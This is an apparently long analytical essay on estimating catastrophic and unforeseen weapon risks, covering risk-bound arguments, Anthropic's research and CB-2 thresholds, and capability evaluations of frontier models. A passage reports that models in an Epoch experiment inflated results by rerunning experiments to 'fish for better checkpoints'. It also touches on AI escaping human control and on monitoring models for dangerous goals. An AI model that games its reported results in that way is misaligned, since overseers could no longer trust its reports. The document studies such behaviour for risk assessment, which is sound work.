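During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller calculated that a fission bomb might be hot enough to start runaway fusion in the atmosphere. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Teller took the problem to Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theorists. Bethe and others concluded that runaway fusion wouldn't happen.

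Three of the project's scientists wrote up the argument in a 1946 report from Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory. At very high temperatures, nitrogen nuclei in the air can react with each other and release energy, which helps to keep the air hot. But the hot air's electrons also give off radiation, which carries energy away because air is too transparent to trap it. The reaction can spread only if the air gains more energy than it loses. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's finding that the loss is larger at every temperature. Where the scientists were unsure of a quantity, they assumed a value that made the reaction more likely to spread.

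The comparison of gain and loss doesn't depend on a bomb's design, so it also applied to bombs that nobody had designed in 1946. But the safety margin shrank at extreme temperatures, though only bombs much larger than any then planned could produce them. The scientists couldn't rule out some more complicated way for the air to burn, and they wanted better experiments. Their bound also covered only a reaction that kept spreading, and they warned that one that died out after a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide disaster through shock and radioactive contamination.

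In 1979, two physicists at Livermore calculated what it would take for a bomb to detonate the oceans. The water would need 20 times as much heavy hydrogen as it contains, and the bomb would need a yield of 20 million megatons of TNT. These figures are more useful to an assessor than the word "impossible" because they show how far actual conditions are from those needed for detonation.

Bounds can also come from experience. The philosopher Toby Ord gives an example in the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1% chance of wiping them out in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. The true risk is therefore much lower, probably below one in 2,000 a century, and that limit includes natural dangers nobody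 has discovered. This record offers no reassurance about new weapons, because humans have lived with nuclear weapons for less than a century and have never lived with mirror bacteria.

A bound that covers every harm that matters is enough for some yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to go ahead with a test or stop funding a supposed weapon.

### When the argument itself is wrong

A bound is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that allows for mistakes:

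P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe, and A means the argument is sound. A safety report gives P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. P(X | not A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

Suppose a report estimates the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is wrong. Suppose also that if the argument is wrong, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possible mistake then adds one in a million to the risk, making the total about a thousand times higher than the report's estimate.

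The answer depends heavily on what happens if the argument is wrong:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is wrong | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million |

A one-in-a-thousand chance of error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper got the scrutiny that papers in top journals get. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get the dose wrong about 1 to 2% of the time. Physicists may be more reliable than either group, but Los Alamos made a serious mistake in the Castle Bravo test of 1954, eight years after its report on the atmosphere. Its scientists predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the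 energy, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

In that case the scientists understood the theory but applied it too narrowly. Sometimes the theory itself is incomplete. Lord Kelvin used the rate at which the Earth loses heat to calculate that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody then knew that radioactivity keeps the planet warm. This kind of failure matters most for bounds on undiscovered physics, and it is the hardest to put a probability on.

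Some people feared that a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, might create a form of matter that would convert the whole planet into the same matter. Physicists answered that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time without destroying the stars, and one team put the risk below two in a billion a year. The team's argument had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step gives about a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in the argument, which is more than a million times the stated risk.

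If such disasters were common, only people on lucky planets would be left to study the question, so the argument from the Earth's survival is weaker than it seems. Ord's figure of 2,000 centuries has the same weakness. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out this problem with the collider argument five years after the collider started running. They corrected for it and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year.

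*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva. With a number that small, practically all the risk comes from the chance that the physicist is wrong.

The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. CERN's safety analysis took a similar approach. It argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge that made them easy for stars to trap, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Real arguments are seldom fully independent, since they often rely on some of the same physics.

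One objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. The same argument could apply to unspecified threats from AI, since a model that a company holds back might have prevented an unknown disaster. The analogy is imperfect because research has produced new weapons before, but an assessor who counts unknown harms should also count unknown benefits.

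The formula is most useful for deciding whether to fund more checking. An official who receives a very low estimate can ask how often such arguments fail and whether a separate team has reached the same result by a different method.

### The trouble with "something else"

The chance of catastrophe if an argument is wrong is hard to estimate because "the argument is wrong" doesn't describe what is true instead. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, call this sort of hypothesis a catch-all. It covers every possibility nobody has listed.

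The statisticians George Barnard and Leonard Savage argued about catch-alls in an exchange published in 1962 and reprinted in *G.A. Barnard* (2017). The probabilities of all possible explanations must add up to one, but Barnard pointed out that nobody can list every explanation. Savage suggested ending the list with "something else" and giving it a small probability. Barnard then asked how likely a penny is to come up heads if "something else" is true. Nobody can say, so nobody can work out how a coin toss should change the probability of "something else". When another statistician, Dennis Lindley, called that probability ε, a symbol mathematicians use for tiny quantities, Barnard replied that it "may be anything up to 1".

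Wenmackers and Romeijn give the example of a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. The inspector assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen follows the rules and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. That result is about three million times more likely if the kitchen breaks the rules, so the evidence against it seems conclusive. Then the inspector realises that the test strips may be contaminated.

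Suppose the inspector had set aside just 1% for "something else" and divided the rest equally between the two kitchens. If "something else" turns out to mean contaminated strips, which always give a positive result, its probability rises from 1% to about 98%. The careless kitchen is still three million times more likely than the careful one, but its probability is under 2%. Fitelson and Thomason (2008) also warn that it isn't always safe to leave out alternatives that look implausible, in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore*.

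Weapons assessors are in a similar position. They may have good grounds for saying that an AI model adds more to biological risk than to radiological risk, and thinking of a new threat needn't change that ratio. But they can't turn the ratio into a total risk without an estimate of the risk from unlisted threats. They also can't conclude that the model is safe by ruling out the listed threats one by one, because, as *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* points out, elimination fails if there are plausible alternatives nobody has thought of.

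The philosopher Abner Shimony recommended not giving the catch-all a number, and Wenmackers and Romeijn agree. That is honest, but it doesn't help a government that has to set a budget.

### Counting how often new classes arrive

An assessor can estimate a probability for the catch-all category by treating new weapon classes as events that happen at some average rate. Suppose three appeared in the past 120 years, say nuclear weapons, nerve agents and cyberattacks, which is a rate of 0.025 a year. If AI packs 50 years of research into five, the expected number of new classes in those five years is 50 × 0.025, or 1.25. If they arrive independently of each other, the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻¹·²⁵, or roughly 71%. At the ordinary pace of research, the chance over five years would be about 12%.

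The 71% assumes that every step towards a new weapon class speeds up tenfold. If laboratory work holds things back, so that only ten years' worth of progress carries through, the expected number is 0.25 and the chance falls to about 22%. The count of past cases matters just as much:

| New classes in the past 120 years | No speed-up (5 years' worth) | 10 years' worth | 50 years' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
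| 1 | 4% | 8% | 34% |
| 3 | 12% | 22% | 71% |
| 6 | 22% | 39% | 92% |

A reasonable person could defend any of these rows. Someone who regards nerve agents as just another poison will count fewer than three, and someone who separates weapons by how they affect the body will count more. An assessor who starts in 1946 and finds only cyberattacks has one case in 80 years, which gives 46% with the full speed-up. Even if three in 120 years is the correct count, three events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval around the 71% runs from about 23% to 97%.

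The method also treats every year of research as equal, although the world did far more research in 2000 than in 1920. New weapon classes don't seem to have become more frequent as research grew, which suggests that they get harder to find and that the 71% is too high. By contrast, *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* argues that the most dangerous risks seem to be the ones people discovered recently, so worse ones may follow, though its author is no more than 50% confident of this. Recently discovered risks may instead seem more dangerous because people know less about them and so overestimate them more easily.

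A new class of weapon can also arrive without causing a disaster. Nerve agents and cyberattacks are both in the count, and neither has come close to ending civilisation. Past data are a poor guide to the chance that a new weapon would. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that such data are mostly unreliable in the extreme range that matters.

### Ord's one in thirty

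In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord estimates a one in 30 chance that an unforeseen, human-caused risk will lead to existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. By existential catastrophe, he means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or something equally permanent. He gives separate estimates of one in 50 for "other" human-caused risks, which include nanotechnology, and one in ten for AI that escapes human control. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that these figures make unforeseen risks about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause such a catastrophe.

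The estimate covers unforeseen accidents as well as weapons, but it leaves out any new weapon that killed millions of people without permanently ruining humanity's future.

Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range from one in 90 to one in ten. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* finds even that surprisingly precise, and suggests that such estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The spread between published figures supports this. The Global Challenges Foundation's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015) puts its "Unknown Consequences" category at 0.1%, about 33 times lower than Ord's figure for a roughly similar disaster.

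*A critique of The Precipice* objects that Ord's numbers rest on intuition and expert opinion, with almost no feedback to show whether they are any good. Its four authors couldn't agree whether such numbers are better than none. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects more firmly to forecasts of extinction from AI, and its objection applies even more strongly to threats that nobody has described. By contrast, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people have to use rough and disputed probabilities whenever they can't avoid a choice, because doing nothing is also a choice.

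That reply seems right but incomplete. A government that spends nothing on unforeseen threats is acting as if they hardly matter, whether or not it writes down a probability. But needing a number doesn't make one in 30 a better guess than one in 1,000.

### Budgets and releases

A very rough estimate can be enough to make a decision if the answer is the same at both ends of the range. Suppose a government could spend $100 million a year on a programme that cut the risk from unforeseen threats by 1%, so that a risk of 0.1% became 0.099%. Count the catastrophe as eight billion deaths, and ignore future generations. At the Foundation's 0.1% a century, the programme would save 800 lives a year on average, at $125,000 each. At Ord's figure it would save about 27,000, at less than $4,000 each. Rich countries routinely pay more than either amount to save a life, so the programme would be worth funding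 on either estimate. But this conclusion depends on the 1% reduction, which is an invented figure. If the programme reduced the risk by only a ten-thousandth as much, the cost at the Foundation's figure would be over a billion dollars per life.

Deciding whether to release a particular AI model is harder. Ord's estimate is the same for every model, so a company can't use it to decide which models to release. The arrival rate has the same problem unless the company knows how much extra research the model makes possible, which it can at least try to measure.

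## General research ability as a proxy

A company can study how much research a model makes possible without knowing what anyone will discover with it. This is the appeal of using general research ability, meaning how well a model does open-ended scientific work across fields, as a proxy for threats that nobody has described. The argument has three premises:

1. Inventing a new class of weapon takes original research, whatever the weapon turns out to be.
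2. A model that can't do original research can't add much to that work.
3. Testers can find out whether a model does original research without having a weapon in mind.

If all three are true, a poor result is reassuring about every novel weapon class at once.

The premise about invention holds even for accidents. Schrader wasn't looking for a weapon when he made tabun, but he was doing skilled, original chemistry. The premise about what a model can add is weaker. Much of research is routine, and a model that never has an original idea can still write the code or search the literature for a person who has one. A good proxy therefore has to measure both what the model can do alone and how much faster people work with it.

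### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, contains the clearest official version of this idea. It sets a threshold for models that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. The policy's examples of such fields are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself.

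For now, though, Anthropic tests only AI research. It says this field probably suits the current strengths of AI systems and is easier to assess than the others, and that faster AI research could by itself make all the other threats develop very quickly. When it first added a threshold for AI research, in October 2024, it also suggested that the ability might be an early warning sign for automated research in other fields.

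A model crosses the threshold if it meets either of two tests:

- **Substitution.** Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five.
- **Acceleration.** Anthropic sees or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, automation is plausibly a substantial part of the reason, and the trend seems likely to speed up further if it continues. The normal rate here means both the rate the company would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the work.

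Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years' worth into one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms, for a ninefold improvement overall. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive might not be enough, because doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the progress.

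The acceleration test partly addresses the weakness in the premise, since it counts help to human researchers even if the model has no ideas of its own. But Anthropic designed the threshold to catch the start of rapid AI self-improvement, and it fits weapons research less well. A government that wanted a new weapon might be willing to pay 50 times the cost of human researchers. In July the company decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI's help merely offset a slowdown from other causes. That makes sense for self-improvement, where the worry is a self-reinforcing trend, but the extra research would still matter for weapons. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

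### Compute, indices and benchmarks

Lawmakers have tended to use a cruder proxy, training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and nobody has to design a test.

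A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's example, developers can match a model that took 10²⁶ operations with only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. Effective compute corrects for this by counting efficiency gains as extra computing power. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a repeat of the full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of post-training improvements. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months. Deciding when to run better tests seems the best use of compute measurements.

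A capability index combines many tests into one score. The best-known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, maintained by the research group Epoch AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes it as a basket of more than 40 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. An index is harder to distort than a single benchmark, but its scale is partly a matter of choice. Suppose the best model scores 10, 20 and 40 in three successive years. The yearly gain has doubled from 10 points to 20, but each score is still twice the one before. Whether progress has accelerated depends on which description better reflects real ability, so "double the rate" is an ambiguous test.

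High scores also don't guarantee good work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two models at the top of Epoch's index failed to meet Epoch's standard for its own employees on real tasks from its office. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had averaged 65% on such tasks, which include graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks.

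Scientific benchmarks come closer to measuring the ability to invent, but most of them consist of questions whose answers somebody already knows. An inventor has to choose the question and then recognise a promising answer without an answer key.

### Whether abilities rise together

Any single proxy works best if a model's abilities rise together. They do to some extent, since newer models usually beat older ones at most things, but there are large exceptions. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest level of a very difficult mathematics benchmark, up from below 10% for an earlier Claude model. But when Epoch AI asked Fable 5 to invent a way of training AI, it got almost nowhere.

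OpenAI's ratings are uneven too. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry, but below High for AI self-improvement. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the thresholds aren't equally demanding. The High threshold in biology concerns helping novices with known threats, which takes much less originality than research does.

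Mathematics is the hardest case for Anthropic's choice of AI research as the field to test. In 2026, AI settled famous open problems in mathematics while AI agents were still failing at open-ended AI research. A model that fails at AI research could therefore still make discoveries in another field, most likely one where a computer can check ideas quickly. Testing several fields would be safer than relying on one, but it would cost more.

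AI research also draws on many different abilities. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides it into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far AI can automate it. Two models with the same average rating could be good at quite different tasks.

### Two attempts to measure original research

Epoch AI published the more controlled of two recent experiments in October 2026, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). The group chose a recent human invention, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. It then asked two models that had never seen the paper describing it, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a technique that would perform as well. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialised processors and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, program them, run experiments and decide what to try next.

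Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But its technique slowed training, and when Epoch compared the methods after equal training time, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all.

Both models also exaggerated their results by rerunning nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A weapons programme that relied on such a model would have to check all the model's results, as Epoch did, which would use up some of the time the model saved.

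By the time Epoch finished writing up the test, newer models were available, but they had probably seen the paper in training. They did better but still didn't match the original method. Their results are some evidence of how well they can carry out a known idea, but reveal little about whether they can invent one. Any test of this kind soon goes out of date, because it needs a discovery good enough to serve as a standard and recent enough that the model doesn't know it.

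Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, solved that problem by using unpublished papers. They gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference, six days for each, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credits for experiments. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help. The researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the agents' two papers and firmly rejected both, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6.

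The agents had ideas but lacked judgement. They proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken, and one paper earned 3 out of 4 for originality. But they dismissed promising hypotheses after trying them on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and finished with more than half of the budget unspent. When other AI systems reviewed their drafts and pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, the agents responded by adding caveats.

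Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) also acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the position they are known for in the debate about AI self-improvement might have influenced the study. But a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways when the team repeated one of the experiments with different software.

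Both experiments used models that companies have since replaced, and Owen and Bye stress how fast the scores are rising. On narrower problems, models already contribute ideas. The LessWrong post *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that in a contest to train a small image-recognition program as fast as possible, earlier models mostly adjusted the length of the training schedule, while Fable added innovations to an existing solution.

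### A faster company with mediocre researchers

Measurements of acceleration are more worrying. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models.

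These findings are compatible with the failures in the two experiments, because people at Anthropic still supply judgement while models do much of the engineering. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the slowest part of a project soon determines its overall speed, which limits how much this can help. If AI did half the work a hundred times faster and the other half no faster, the project would still take 50.5% of its original time. Weapons research would probably gain less from the same help, because more of it happens in laboratories.

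The outside evidence is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, to avoid helping other AI developers, is legitimate, but the redactions mean outsiders have to trust METR's reading of a measure that is already imprecise.

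### When every model passes

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer measure improvement. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out an earlier version of its threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, noted that its methods were saturating but still rated the risk from automated research as very low. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR said it did not think the evidence adequately supported that conclusion.

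In its next report, in August, Anthropic acknowledged that its clearest tests no longer registered gains in ability, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It judged that AI had made its own research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR responded in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but that the models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. In November, another METR study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that abilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

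Saturation damages this proxy more than most, because nearly all of its value lies in the chance that a model will fail. Once every new model scores close to full marks, assessors have to rely on staff surveys, interviews and estimates of how fast the company is moving. Harder tests exist, and the agents in the Kirgis study scored far below full marks. But experts took days to review each paper, so a company would struggle to repeat the study for every model.

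### What a result is worth

The value of a research test depends on how often it gives false positives and false negatives. A model tests positive if it seems able to do original research. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of models are dangerous, meaning they could give real help in inventing a new class of weapon, and the rest are harmless. Suppose also that 95% of dangerous models and 40% of harmless ones test positive.

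Out of 10,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and 95 of those test positive. But 3,960 of the 9,900 harmless models also test positive. Dangerous models therefore account for 95 of the 4,055 positive results, so a positive result raises the estimated probability that a model is dangerous from 1% to about 2.3%. Only 5 of the 5,945 negative results come from dangerous models, so a negative result lowers that probability to about 0.08%, roughly a twelfth of the original figure.

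The balance changes if the test gets worse:

| Dangerous models that test positive | Harmless models that test positive | Risk after a positive result | Risk after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 2.3% | 0.08% |
| 95% | 90% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| 60% | 40% | 1.5% | 0.7% |

In the middle row, most harmless models are also good at research, so only one model in ten tests negative and a positive result is almost no evidence that a model is dangerous. In the bottom row, the test misses many dangerous models, so a negative result is barely reassuring.

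No research test can settle whether the 1% starting figure is right. An assessor who starts from one in 10,000 instead ends up with about one in 4,200 after a positive result. Assigning a probability to "something else" therefore remains a problem, though disagreement over the starting figure matters less after a negative result.

### Objections to the proxy

The proxy could miss specialised tools. A program that designs proteins or predicts crystals would fail any test of general research, yet it might supply the one result that an inventor lacked (the bottom row of the table). American officials recognised a version of this problem in 2023, when a presidential order, since revoked, set the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at a thousandth of the compute it set for other models.

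Defenders of the proxy can reply that a specialised tool works only in the field its makers chose, so testers in that field know where to look. Its user must also supply the original insight that a result could cause harm in a way nobody had considered. This reply is fairly convincing for new mechanisms but much less so for new poisons, because a user looking for a poison already knows what kind of harm they want. Testers can also reduce what the proxy misses by giving a general model access to the specialised programs that a real user could connect to it.

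Another objection is that strong models will always trigger a warning. That is already nearly true of the easier tests, and the middle row of the table shows the result. The best response is to estimate how much research a model adds, rather than give a yes-or-no answer. This could help assessors estimate how often new weapon classes will arrive, which depends heavily on how much research speeds up. METR's finding can't provide this estimate by itself, because it covers one company's progress on well-defined tasks in one field. Assessors would need similar measurements from chemistry, physics and engineering.

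A model that can discover how a disease works may also be able to discover a new way to harm people, and no general test will separate these abilities. If a positive result on such a test meant a ban on release, then on the figures above almost 98% of the banned models would be harmless, and the world would lose whatever medicine and engineering they could have contributed. This is a strong objection to a ban, but a much weaker one to precautions that leave scientists free to use the model.

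A positive result doesn't identify a weapon to guard against, which makes it harder to choose precautions. A company worried about pathogens can train a filter to block certain questions about them, but it can't do that for an unspecified threat. Anthropic therefore plans general measures at this threshold. It plans to do ambitious research into protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers, keep complete records of its AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour, and check its models systematically for dangerous goals. Once the threshold is crossed, Anthropic must also get outside review of any risk report with significant redactions. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to building such a model, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

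Protecting a model against theft and recording what employees do with it both work regardless of what someone intends to build. Misuse by ordinary users is harder to guard against. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but it does not commit to meeting that standard on its own. It is hard to see how any company could meet it for an unspecified threat, because someone taking the first steps towards an unknown weapon may ask the same questions as any other scientist.

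## Testing AI for novel chemical and biological weapons

Testing is easier if testers can assume the new weapon will be chemical or biological. They don't know which agent somebody might invent, but they know roughly what inventing one involves and can ask specialists to judge the work. Anthropic tests its models for the ability to invent such agents and publishes much of its reasoning, which makes its assessments the nearest thing to a working test for novelty.

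### Two thresholds and a change of wording

Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological (CB) weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known weapon that could cause a catastrophe. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

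Anthropic has changed its wording on novel weapons several times. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. By early 2026, its CB-2 threshold covered models that could significantly help teams backed by experts. Since 26 May 2026, CB-2 has covered only models that can stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists.

Anthropic explains the new test in footnotes. The test concerns a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top universities. A model crosses the threshold if the team could use it to do everything from designing an agent to deploying it, and if, with AI models no better than those of 2023, the team would have to recruit one of a few hundred specialists to do the same work.

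The new threshold is clearer than the old one, which used the phrase "significant help" and could mean almost anything. The new threshold can also be harder for a model to cross. Two weeks after the change, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 that the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success. That sounds like significant help to an expert-backed team, so Mythos 5 might well have crossed CB-2 under the old wording.

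### The evidence on Mythos 5

Anthropic releases its strongest models in two forms. Fable is the public version, with extra safeguards, and Mythos is the same model with fewer restrictions, for vetted users. Anthropic bases its CB-2 decisions on Mythos. For some tests, it used an earlier version with the refusal training removed.

Some of the evidence came from specialists in chemical and biological defence, who worked with Mythos 5 and rated how much it helped. They described it as the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it did work they would normally have taken to a consultant.

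Anthropic also ran trials with people, and the strongest sign of danger came from a trial with a harmless task. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams scored higher than all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

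Testers would expect this result if a model could replace specialists. But with only six teams, luck could hide a real advantage for the specialists. Every team also had the model, so the graders had to guess how long the work would take without it. A chemistry trial did have a comparison group, with seven chemists using the model and three using only the internet. The model helped considerably, but three people are too few to show by how much.

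The automated tests used harmless prediction and design problems from Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. The data were unpublished, so no model could have learned the answers in training. Dyno had given one of the problems to 57 top people in the American job market for this work, and Mythos 5 matched the best of them. Anthropic considers such skill necessary for designing a new biological agent but far from sufficient.

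### Why Anthropic decided that neither model crossed CB-2

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was close to CB-2 but below it. The model was good at recombining and extending published knowledge, but it rarely suggested anything that reviewers considered truly new. Its strategic judgement was also poor. It accepted whatever framing the user gave it, went ahead with plans after noticing flaws in them, and overlooked how errors build up over a long project.

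Most of the tests that produced a score therefore pointed towards danger, while the reassuring evidence was mainly opinion about the model's originality and judgement, which are much harder to measure. Anthropic also could not check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work. It called its conclusion "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models", and thought AI might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

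Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reaches the same conclusion about a slightly more capable model. When Anthropic repeated the crop exercise with five teams, the specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell them from the others. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

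The experts rated the model's help from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few people in the world could offer). No Claude model has yet received a 4. The biologists' median score for Mythos 5.1 was 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while another gave it 0. With one of three reviewers disagreeing so sharply, choosing different reviewers could easily change the result.

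Anthropic also suspects that the version its experts used, which lacked the training to refuse harmful requests, had worse judgement than the finished model. The test may therefore have understated what Mythos 5.1 can do. The company kept its conclusion because it saw similar weaknesses in the finished model, but it lowered its confidence a little.

### Adding safeguards below the threshold

Anthropic strengthened the safeguards for both models anyway. When it released Fable 5 in June, it added classifiers that detect requests for advanced biological research and pass them to a less capable model. Vetted researchers could apply for fuller access. The company kept these restrictions for Fable 5.1. They are stricter than those on the weaker Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic treats as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The company admitted that it chose broad coverage over precision to launch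 Fable 5 sooner, so the classifiers presumably blocked some harmless research.

If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to a wider range of uses. It roughly did this anyway, so crossing the threshold would have made little difference to those protections. At CB-2, Anthropic also promises to identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon and advise policymakers on how to detect them early.

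These safeguards are weakest against the attackers CB-2 mainly concerns. Classifiers don't help if a government steals the model and runs it on its own computers. Anthropic thought a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's unrestricted biological abilities, though it didn't believe such states were prioritizing this. It rated the overall risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model.

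Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that it probably fell short of CB-2, but they had concerns about how Anthropic had decided this. The decision depended on subjective ratings, possibly from fewer than ten experts, and such reviews take time that companies may not have as models improve faster. In one automated test, the reviewers estimated that people had two to ten times the model's resources, so giving the model more might have raised its score. They were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of its chemical and biological evidence, although METR had tested the model's ability to do AI research. The reviewers' agreement is only mildly reassuring, because they had to rely on what Anthropic chose to publish.

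### Whether the new wording is too narrow

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls replacing scarce experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one. The new wording leaves out speed, for example. A government that employs some of the world's best specialists doesn't need a model to replace them. If a model made those specialists ten times faster, the danger could increase greatly without the model crossing the CB-2 threshold.

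A team might also lack only one piece of knowledge. Anthropic argued that a model with poor strategic judgement was unlikely to be much use in a single conversation. Mowshowitz replied that the missing piece may be a specific fact or technique, which a model could supply without such judgement. Anthropic's threshold might cover this case if only a top specialist could otherwise have helped, but evidence of the model's poor strategic judgement would offer little reassurance.

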